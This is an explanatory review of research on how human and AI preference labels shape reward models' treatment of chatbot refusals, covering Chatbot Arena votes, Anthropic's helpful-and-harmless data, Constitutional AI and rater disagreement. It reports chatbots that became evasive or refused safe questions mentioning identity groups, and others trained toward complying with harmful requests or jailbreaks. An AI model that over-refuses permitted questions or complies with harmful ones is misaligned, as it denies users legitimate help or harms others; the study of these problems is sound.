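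Developers often train one reward model on several data sets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the chatbot in unexpected ways. If a developer combined Arena's data with Anthropic's, for instance, the score of a refusal could depend partly on how many pairs came from each.

### Flipping 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether changing the votes would fix a reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on Arena data. It got 8.9% of the items right on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to score a proper refusal above three complying answers. Random scores would get 25%, so the model had learned to rank refusals low rather than just failing to learn about harm.

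The researchers then swapped the labels on the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the chosen answer. They retrained the reward model with different numbers of swaps. At 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy reached 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error of the original.

This is stronger evidence about training data than the Zephyr and Skywork comparisons, in which the pairs differed. Here the requests, answers and starting model stayed the same, so the swapped labels must have caused the improvement. The swapped labels were also few compared with the votes in the two Arena releases the researchers used, which numbered about 240,000 before filtering.

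The corrected model was still far behind the leading reward models. More seriously, every swap trained it to score a refusal higher, and the safety part of RewardBench 2 has no harmless requests to test whether it now favors refusals in general. Stable scores on mathematics and instructions don't rule this out, because those questions rarely sound dangerous. Running both versions of the model on the 250 harmless XSTest pairs from the first RewardBench would be a simple check.

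Some of the swaps may well have trained the reward model on the wrong preference. One published example of a strong refusal pair is a request for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor, who hints at having eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it and the other declined because the scene implied harmful acts. Many content policies would allow dark humour of this kind, and under those policies the original vote was right. A more careful procedure would swap only the votes on requests first judged to be harmful. Skywork's developers followed the same principle when they built their safety pairs.

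The votes also affect Arena's ranking of chatbots. Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Arena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 112 points implies winning about 66% of the time. The size of these shifts depends partly on the method, because swapping a label turns a refusing chatbot's loss into a win, whereas deleting the vote would only have removed the loss.

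### Chatbots trained on Arena votes

The relabelling experiment trained a reward model but did not use it to train a chatbot. A year earlier, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had trained chatbots on Arena votes. They took Tulu 2 13B, a chatbot that had learned only from example answers, and trained separate copies on different preference data sets with DPO. Their safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, which measures how often a chatbot writes toxic text when given hateful prompts.

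Tulu 2 scored 91.8 on safety before training on Chatbot Arena votes. Training on votes published in 2023 reduced the score to 67.3, and training on those published in 2024 reduced it to 58.1. None of the other data sets lowered it below 89.5. XSTest also penalises needless refusals, so a chatbot that had only become less cautious about safe questions would have gained points. The fall must reflect more toxic text, more compliance with unsafe questions, or both. Ivison and colleagues concluded that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers.

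Developers still have a reason to use the votes, because the 2023 batch raised the chatbot's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8, one of the larger gains in the study.

The damage came from a small part of the data. Pasch appears to have analysed the 2024 batch, because removing the ties from Pasch's 49,938 pairs leaves roughly the 34,269 that Ivison and colleagues used. By Pasch's figures, ethical refusals lost about 1,350 of those votes and won about 210. The moderation tool had flagged the request in only about 340 of those losses. Losing refusals therefore made up about 4% of the training pairs, although other pairs may have added to the damage by rewarding toxic answers over milder ones.

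Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on the 2023 votes, then used it to train the chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot's safety score fell to 79.4, about half the drop under DPO. DPO trains directly on the published answers, including the toxic ones that won. With PPO, the chatbot learns from answers it writes itself, and Tulu 2 rarely wrote unsafe ones before this training. This could explain the smaller drop, though the researchers didn't test it.

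Tulu 2's safety score barely changed when Ivison and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, ending at 91.9 with DPO and 91.8 with PPO. This is surprising given how poorly UltraRM judged refusals. Perhaps few of UltraFeedback's requests invite a refusal, so training on them seldom affects how the model refuses. A reward model's mistakes about refusals can do more damage when the training requests bring them out, as many requests from Arena visitors do.

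### How judge models rate the same refusals

Developers who don't trust users' votes can ask a language model to choose instead. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the Arena pairs to two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among users.

Part of this increase comes from how rarely the judge models declared ties. Users tied on 31% of ordinary answers, GPT-4o on 9% and Llama on 3%. Leaving out ties gives a fairer comparison:

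| Judge | Ethical refusals that won | Technical refusals that won |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

The judge models penalized ethical refusals much less than users did, but penalized technical refusals about as much. Pasch found a similar pattern after accounting for length, similarity to the request and the type of rival answer. An ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

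Pasch suspects that safety training led the judge models to rate answers higher when they cite ethical concerns, but the study didn't test this. Another, simpler factor may be that the judge models didn't write the requests, so they didn't need the answers.

Whether the judge models' ratings are better than users' depends on which refusals they favoured, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o seldom favoured needless refusals in RewardBench, so the refusals it rated more favourably than users did here may have been mainly warranted ones. Even so, it voted against ethical refusals in the Arena data more often than for them. A reward model trained on a judge model's votes instead of users' would learn a weaker preference against refusals, but might still learn one.

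### What users do when they aren't voting

Most conversations with chatbots involve no vote, but users often react in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for praise and complaints in two large collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the Chatbot Arena site, and WildChat, which comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations. If people dislike refusals as much as the Arena votes suggest, refusals should be common among the answers that drew complaints.

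Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled 1,000 conversation turns with negative feedback, 1,000 with positive feedback and 1,000 at random from each of two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Refusals made up around 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the three groups. The researchers conclude that users generally complain about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals.

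This conflicts with the Arena results less than it might seem. Ethical refusals were just as rare on Arena, at 2.7% of answers, so they can't account for much of users' overall dissatisfaction there either. Votes measure how people react when a refusal does happen, and those reactions determine how a reward model scores refusals.

The matching rates are still puzzling, because answers that users hate ought to draw more than their share of complaints. The measurements may be too rough to detect the excess. At these rates, a sample of 1,000 contains at most a few dozen refusals. In a hand-checked set of full conversations, GPT-4o-mini, which identified the feedback, correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither. Users who meet a refusal may also leave without complaining, so there is no next message to analyse.

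Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found evidence of this. Chatbot outputs are partly random, so the same chatbot sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. The study covered 15 chatbots in the same two collections, limited to requests with at least a slight risk of harmful content. Of 13 estimates precise enough to use, seven showed a drop, ranging from about 3 points for one set of GPT-4o conversations to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-3.5 was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to users who tried the refused request again.

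Learning from users' praise in the logs is no safer than learning from Arena votes. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise chatbots for not refusing improper requests. Some users were encouraging a chatbot to go further after getting past its restrictions. A developer who treated praise as a sign of a good answer would reward chatbots for complying with these requests. Rewarding chatbots for keeping users in the conversation has a similar problem, because a user who leaves after failing to get dangerous instructions counts against the chatbot.

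## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: two objectives in one score

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, told its paid labellers what to judge, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena vote by whatever standard they like. Some labellers compared answers for helpfulness and others for harm, and Anthropic then trained a single reward model on both kinds of comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and the models. By late 2024 the data set had more than 1,000 citations and developers had trained over 200 models on it, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024).

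### Two sets of instructions

For the helpfulness data, workers asked a chatbot for help with any task that involved only text. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the chatbot into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. So these workers, unlike Arena visitors, had no reason to vote against a refusal, even though they wrote dangerous requests.

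Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and harmlessness conversations to get worse.

Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' intuition. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

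The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches, which used improved chatbots, added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness, so about 73% of all the comparisons are for helpfulness.

### Good at one objective, bad at the other

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind scored far below 50% on the other.

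A model that had learned nothing about harm should get about half of the harmlessness pairs right. The helpfulness model did worse because it had learned to give higher scores to responses that engage with the request, and when the request is harmful, those are often not the preferred responses. The harmlessness model had the reverse problem on the helpfulness pairs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) found a milder conflict in the same data. Its harmlessness model got 49.5% of the helpfulness pairs right, about the same as guessing. The paper used a different language model, which may explain the difference.

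Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved the problem for Anthropic's bigger models. Bai and colleagues tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models did better on both kinds of comparison and depended less on the exact mixture. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

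Combining tasks doesn't in itself make a reward model worse. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, large reward models did as well on every task as models trained on that task alone. A good summary is good under both sets of instructions, unlike a detailed answer to a dangerous request, which is good under one and bad under the other.

### What pooling does to the score

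To see how one score can fail, suppose every pair contrasts a complying answer with a refusal. Three quarters of the requests are harmless, and labellers prefer the complying answer in 90% of those pairs. The rest are harmful, and labellers prefer the refusal in 90% of those. Overall, 70% of the labels favour complying (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

If the reward model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, it has to use the same gap d between the two scores everywhere. Its average loss is

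loss(d) = −0.7 × log σ(d) − 0.3 × log σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7:

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The complying answer scores 0.85 higher for every request, including the harmful ones. The reward model's ranking matches 90% of the labels on harmless requests and 10% of those on harmful ones. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a gap of 0.85 fits the labels best. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests the gap would be zero, and with a majority of harmful ones refusals would score higher for every request.

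A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model magnifies the effect of such a gap. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.001, which they thought might be too small to matter. In theory, a gap of 0.85 would then make the chatbot choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time, but real training stops well short of that.

### When the reward model can tell requests apart

The example does not hold if the reward model can recognise harmful requests. A model that recognised them perfectly would learn to score complying above refusing by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, on harmless requests, and refusing above complying by the same amount on harmful ones, so one score would serve both objectives.

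Bai and colleagues suspect that their mixed models do something like this, first classifying the request and then scoring the answer accordingly. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They used only the internal activity of the 52-billion-parameter model to measure how far each request lay from typical helpfulness requests. This distance separated harmful requests from helpfulness requests with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85 when they used no harmful examples, and 0.94 when they used ten. Smaller models separated the requests less well, which may be why their accuracy depended more on the mixture.

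Imperfect recognition can produce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the reward model in the example recognises 80% of the harmful requests but also misclassifies 10% of the harmless ones as harmful. Among the requests it treats as harmful, about 32% of the labels favour complying, so refusing scores 0.76 higher. Among the rest, about 84% favour complying, so complying scores 1.69 higher. The model scores complying higher for a fifth of the harmful requests and refusing higher for a tenth of the harmless ones.

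The two kinds of request in Anthropic's data are perhaps too easy to separate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the type of request and the labelling objective are perfectly correlated. Annotators compared answers to the ordinary requests only on helpfulness, and answers to the provocative requests only on harm. The subjects also differ. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness data, and digital piracy, alcohol and racial slurs in the harmlessness data.

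A reward model could therefore learn to recognise harmful requests by their vocabulary alone. It would do well on test pairs from the same data but might still prefer a refusal when a user asks how to kill a Python process.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a general theory of how "hidden context" affects reward models. Hidden context is anything that influences a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's values or the instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training produces a model that ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the other available answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all answers, and a model that can give any answer any score.

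The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly labellers prefer one answer to another. Suppose labellers judging helpfulness value a dangerous answer 1 point more than a refusal, while labellers judging harm value it 10 points less. If three quarters of the labels concern helpfulness, the dangerous answer is worse by 1.75 points on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75), but it still wins 75% of its comparisons with the refusal and gets the higher score.

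The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of labels concern helpfulness and 40% concern harm. There are three possible answers: dangerous instructions, a refusal with an explanation, and a curt apology. Labellers judging helpfulness prefer them in that order, while those judging harm put the explained refusal first, the apology second and the instructions last.

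| Answer | Wins against instructions | Wins against explained refusal | Wins against curt apology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt apology | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The explained refusal gets the highest score, even though 60% of labels favour the instructions over it. If the developer removed the curt apology from the data, the instructions would score highest. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore change even if people's opinions of both stay the same.

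Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average valuation from comparisons alone. They propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range should be wide where the hidden context matters, for example when an answer is helpful but harmful. A developer can then penalise such answers by using a score near the bottom of the range.

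They tested this on Anthropic's data with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. The last row of the table uses the 1st percentile of the predicted range as the score.

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
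| Harmlessness, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious distributional score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets fell between the two models trained on one set each, on both measures. Cautious scoring roughly halved its errors on jailbreaks and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Without cautious scoring, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so predicting a range of scores wasn't enough on its own.

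The helpfulness pairs are a weak check for over-refusal because they contain mostly ordinary requests. A cautious score might penalise good answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, but the experiment didn't test any such questions. A developer who has recorded which instructions produced each label can also train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did for Llama 2.

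### How the chatbot became evasive

Early in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. From the pooling example, we would expect the opposite problem, a chatbot that complied too readily, because helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's data.

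They attribute this to a difference in difficulty. To earn a very good score on a harmful request, a chatbot only has to recognise it and reply "I can't answer that". Earning a high score for helpfulness takes much more skill. The measured scores support this explanation. On provocative requests, the trained chatbot's answers scored near the top of the range in the training data, while its answers to ordinary requests scored well within the range. Training had pushed harmlessness too far before helpfulness caught up.

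The labelling instructions made the problem worse by having workers continue each provocative conversation from the more harmful answer. As a result, the data contained few good replies to harmful requests after the first turn. The reward model could learn what to penalise, but it had little data from which to learn to score a thoughtful refusal above a stock one. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, an approach they compared to a hostage negotiator's.

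Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more ordinary requests during reinforcement learning. For future data, it recommended having workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. It had tried something similar early on, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful answers and then pick the least harmful one.

### What the labels actually reward

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that had won the harmlessness comparisons and sorted them by hand. The chatbot refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and offered advice, in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the request or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. Only one person judged each conversation, so the proportions are approximate.

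This helps explain why even ArmoRM, which judges refusals well, agreed with so few of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. In many of the pairs, a reward model has to choose between two harmful answers, or prefer a confused answer to a harmful one.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers in 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's data were safe. In only 3,969 pairs, or 8%, was the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. The rejected answer was safe in 87% of the pairs, so most of the labels must reflect some other difference, often helpfulness.

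To see what a chatbot would learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on it with DPO and tested them on XSTest. They chose models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from Anthropic's data.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe questions | Refused unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
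| GPT-2 large | Both | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Both | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Both | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse, but not very selectively. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their count included some answers that only apologised for not understanding. The models had learned to give such apologies too, presumably from the many winning answers that contained them.

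Single words also seem to have influenced refusals. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data. On safe questions that differed only in the group mentioned, GPT-2 refused 92% of those mentioning "African American" and 20% of those mentioning "older".

Removing every pair whose request mentioned one of 50 identity terms reduced needless refusals in GPT-2 and OPT, but not in Pythia. All three models also refused fewer unsafe questions, so part of the improvement may have come from having less harmlessness data.

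Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that crude objectives and poor data cause much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety, which researchers too often treat as inevitable. Their results on identity terms support this, since refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group doesn't make anyone safer. Some conflict would remain even with perfect data, because a person who wants dangerous instructions will find a refusal unhelpful.

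*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), a more recent analysis, seems to suggest that refusals hardly matter in this data. It studied the public release, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, and found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers. Adding a label for whether each answer was a refusal raised the best reward model's area under the ROC curve only from 0.74 to 0.76, while a toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

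Those refusal rates are implausibly high for data that consists mostly of ordinary requests for help, so the refusal measure was probably detecting something other than refusals. Even with a perfect measure, one would expect a weak overall effect when the two objectives are pooled. If refusals tend to win on harmful requests and lose on harmless ones, the effects cancel out in the average. A useful test would measure the effect separately for harmful and harmless requests.

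### OpenAI puts helpfulness first

OpenAI avoided conflicting labels by giving one objective priority. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers put helpfulness first in the training comparisons. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because OpenAI cared more about those. OpenAI didn't do the same in training because that would have required difficult decisions about how the model should behave, which it left for later.

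This makes the labels more consistent, but it removes the information a reward model needs to learn when to refuse. If labellers preferred complying in 90% of pairs for both harmful and harmless requests, the gap would be 2.20 in favour of complying for both, even if the model could recognise harmful requests. Anthropic's labels conflict, but a sufficiently capable reward model can learn from them that the right answer depends on the request.

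### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (December 2022) acknowledged that their workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In response, Anthropic replaced all human harmlessness labels with those of a language model, which judged answers against 16 short written principles that the researchers called a constitution.

The process starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful. It answers a provocative request, often harmfully, then criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In one example, the chatbot first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewritten answer advises against breaking in because it invades the neighbour's privacy. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the researchers train a new chatbot on the rewritten answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

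The new chatbot then writes two answers to each provocative request, and a language model judges which one better fits a principle. The researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so Constitutional AI still combines both objectives in one score. Harmlessness comparisons made up a larger share than before, about 57%, so the reduction in evasiveness can't have come from giving harmlessness less weight.

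The labels also record the judge's confidence. If the judge gives one answer a 70% probability of being better, the training target is 70%, which again corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Step-by-step reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

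In comparisons by crowdworkers, the resulting chatbots were less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. The researchers describe them as "virtually never evasive" and say they usually explained their objections to harmful requests. When trained for too long, some chatbots became preachy or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests.

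The comparison with the earlier chatbots wasn't entirely even. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the earlier reward model had learned from labels collected without that instruction. Under the new standard, the harmlessness scores of the chatbot trained on human labels for both objectives fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The new method produced the kind of refusal Anthropic now wanted, but the results don't separate the effect of the AI labels from the effect of the new instruction. Human labellers given the same instruction might have produced a similar improvement.

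The evaluation also focused on how the chatbot handled harmful requests and didn't measure how often it mistook harmless requests for harmful ones. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was still making that error a year later.

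## When people disagree about the right refusal

Anthropic's labellers and researchers often disagreed about which answer was better. With refusals, people can disagree about whether an answer is a refusal, whether the request called for one, and which of two refusals is better. A preference label mixes these questions because it shows only which answer the labeller preferred.

### Five answers to the same question

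For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's answers. The participants imagined asking each question for a given reason, either benign or malicious. For example, they imagined asking how to start a fire without matches, either to prepare for a camping trip or to be able to destroy evidence of a crime.

GPT-4o wrote five types of answer to each of 20 questions. A flat refusal only declined, and an explained refusal also gave a reason. A redirection declined but offered safer information on a related subject. Partial compliance discussed the subject in general terms, leaving out usable details without indicating that anything was missing. Full compliance answered the question. Each participant rated eight answers on seven-point scales, four that complied fully and one of each other type, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

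| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Participants liked full compliance best on every measure. Partial compliance came second, lowering satisfaction by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for a flat refusal. This fits Pasch's results from Chatbot Arena, where answers that raised an ethical concern and then helped did much better than refusals.

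Participants also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though the partial answers concealed that they left something out. A chatbot could give the same general information and say what it was withholding, but the experiment didn't include such an answer.

### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the asker's motive had almost no effect on the ratings. They also report that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones, but their own figures suggest the opposite.

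The problem lies in the design. For half of the participants, the chatbot complied fully with benign requests and gave one of the other four answers to malicious ones. For the other half it did the reverse. Anyone who knows the motive and the type of answer therefore also knows which half the participant was in. The researchers' regression includes all three as separate influences, so it can't tell them apart, and its individual coefficients are arbitrary. The sums of the coefficients are still meaningful, and they give the following drops in ratings compared with full compliance:

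| Type of answer | Satisfaction, benign | Satisfaction, malicious | Appropriateness, benign | Appropriateness, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Explained refusal | 3.16 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| Redirection | 3.01 | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.41 |
| Flat refusal | 3.94 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 1.66 |

Every refusal lowered ratings less when the motive was malicious. A flat refusal lowered ratings of ethical appropriateness by 3.05 points for benign askers but only 1.66 for malicious ones, so participants took the motive into account. They still preferred full compliance for both motives, and rated it only about 0.3 points lower when the motive was malicious.

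That preference is less alarming given that the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Most content policies would call for a full answer, and the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content. The experiment therefore shows how people react to evasive answers to ordinary questions, and is weaker evidence about refusals of dangerous requests.

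The participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in role. All the participants lived in the United States. Each exchange was one question and one prewritten answer, so nobody could ask for missing details. In a real conversation, a user who got a vague answer might ask for those details, and the chatbot would then have to supply them or refuse openly.

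### How reward models ranked the same answers

Zheng and colleagues gave the five types of answer to five public reward models, including two from Skywork and one from Ivison and colleagues, and to GPT-4o as a judge. Each model scored the answers with no motive stated, with a benign motive and with a malicious one.

A malicious motive changed most of the rankings. On the mild questions, the models switched from favouring full and partial compliance to flat and explained refusals. They evidently respond to the context of a request as well as its wording.

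The researchers also used 440 questions from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but can be acceptable in the right context. QRM-Gemma and the Tulu model from Ivison and colleagues ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while other models ranked it lower. Depending on which of these reward models developers used, training could make the same chatbot either more likely or less likely to comply.

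The models often ranked partial compliance last among the four alternatives to full compliance, although participants liked it best of the four. Zheng and colleagues want training to correct this mismatch. But participants liked full compliance with malicious requests even more, so their preferences can't be the only standard. A low score for a vague answer may also be right, because a harmless question deserves a full answer, and even general information may be too much if the question is very dangerous. The low score is clearly a mistake only when the general information is safe and the details aren't.

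Training data may explain some of the low scores. The safety pairs in the Skywork mix came from a data set that labels each answer as a refusal or compliance. If a partial answer to a harmful request counted as compliance, the reward model would have learned to score it below a refusal.

Partial answers are also scarce. The nine chatbots that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave them, especially when the motive was malicious. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 chatbots, including newer ones such as GPT-5.3, on 200 harmful prompts. The chatbots complied fully 17% of the time and partially only 4%. Some newer training methods reward partial answers directly.

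### What counts as a refusal

The two studies define partial compliance differently. Zheng and colleagues treat it as a kind of refusal, while Li and colleagues treat it as a separate category, in which the chatbot delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for. Li and colleagues also classify answers by what the chatbot does, because chatbots sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. A vague answer might therefore count as a refusal in one study and as partial compliance in the other. If a reward model scores such an answer above full compliance with a harmful request, whether this improves its should-refuse accuracy depends on the definition.

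People also disagree about what kind of refusal they are looking at. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), four people independently sorted 501 refusals from public training data into 16 categories, such as privacy, legal compliance and missing skills. Each person's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. Many of the refusals gave no clear reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. The researchers had also deliberately picked unusual examples, which probably lowered agreement.

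These figures describe disagreement over why a chatbot refused, since the researchers had already selected the answers as refusals. People agree much better on whether an answer is a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two authors sorted 100 answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance and agreed on every one. They had first refined their definitions in three rounds of practice, so ordinary labellers would probably agree less often.

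The remaining disagreements tend to be about refusals that give some help. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers rated how harmful 1,000 answers about programming tasks were. Their agreement was 0.91 to 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, but they differed on how helpful an answer must be to count as harmless rather than a refusal. The 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also disagreed most often at this boundary, although their overall alpha was 0.80. A precise definition of the boundary can settle many of these cases.

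### Whether the chatbot should have refused

Definitions help less when people disagree about what is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 Americans rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe.

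The raters judged whether a reply was safe, not whether the chatbot should have refused. The questions are related, because a rater who finds a reply unsafe presumably wanted a different one, often a refusal.

The raters' majority view differed from the judgment of Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert judged the reply unsafe and the majority judged it safe, while in 4% the reverse happened. A reward model trained on the majority's view would therefore rate as safe many replies that the experts judged unsafe.

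Raters also disagreed with others in their own demographic group. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured agreement within these groups and found alphas from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women, with most groups between 0.14 and 0.22. About 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", so two people rating at random in these proportions would disagree 53% of the time. At an alpha of 0.18, two raters would still disagree about 43% of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that alpha may understate agreement here, because safe ratings outnumbered unsafe ones by about two to one.

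In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this disagreement. They trained a simple model on each rater's labels to find rules that predicted when that person would call a reply unsafe. They compared these rules with the ones that fitted the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others understood the task but had no clear rule to apply. When the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, the experts called the reply safe, but some raters thought it implicitly accepted what the user had said.

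Some disagreements were between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The right remedy depends on why people disagree. If raters misunderstand the task, developers can train them. If the policy is vague, developers can clarify it, though people may still apply written rules differently. If groups hold different values, developers have to decide whose judgement should count. A majority vote doesn't show which of these problems caused the disagreement.

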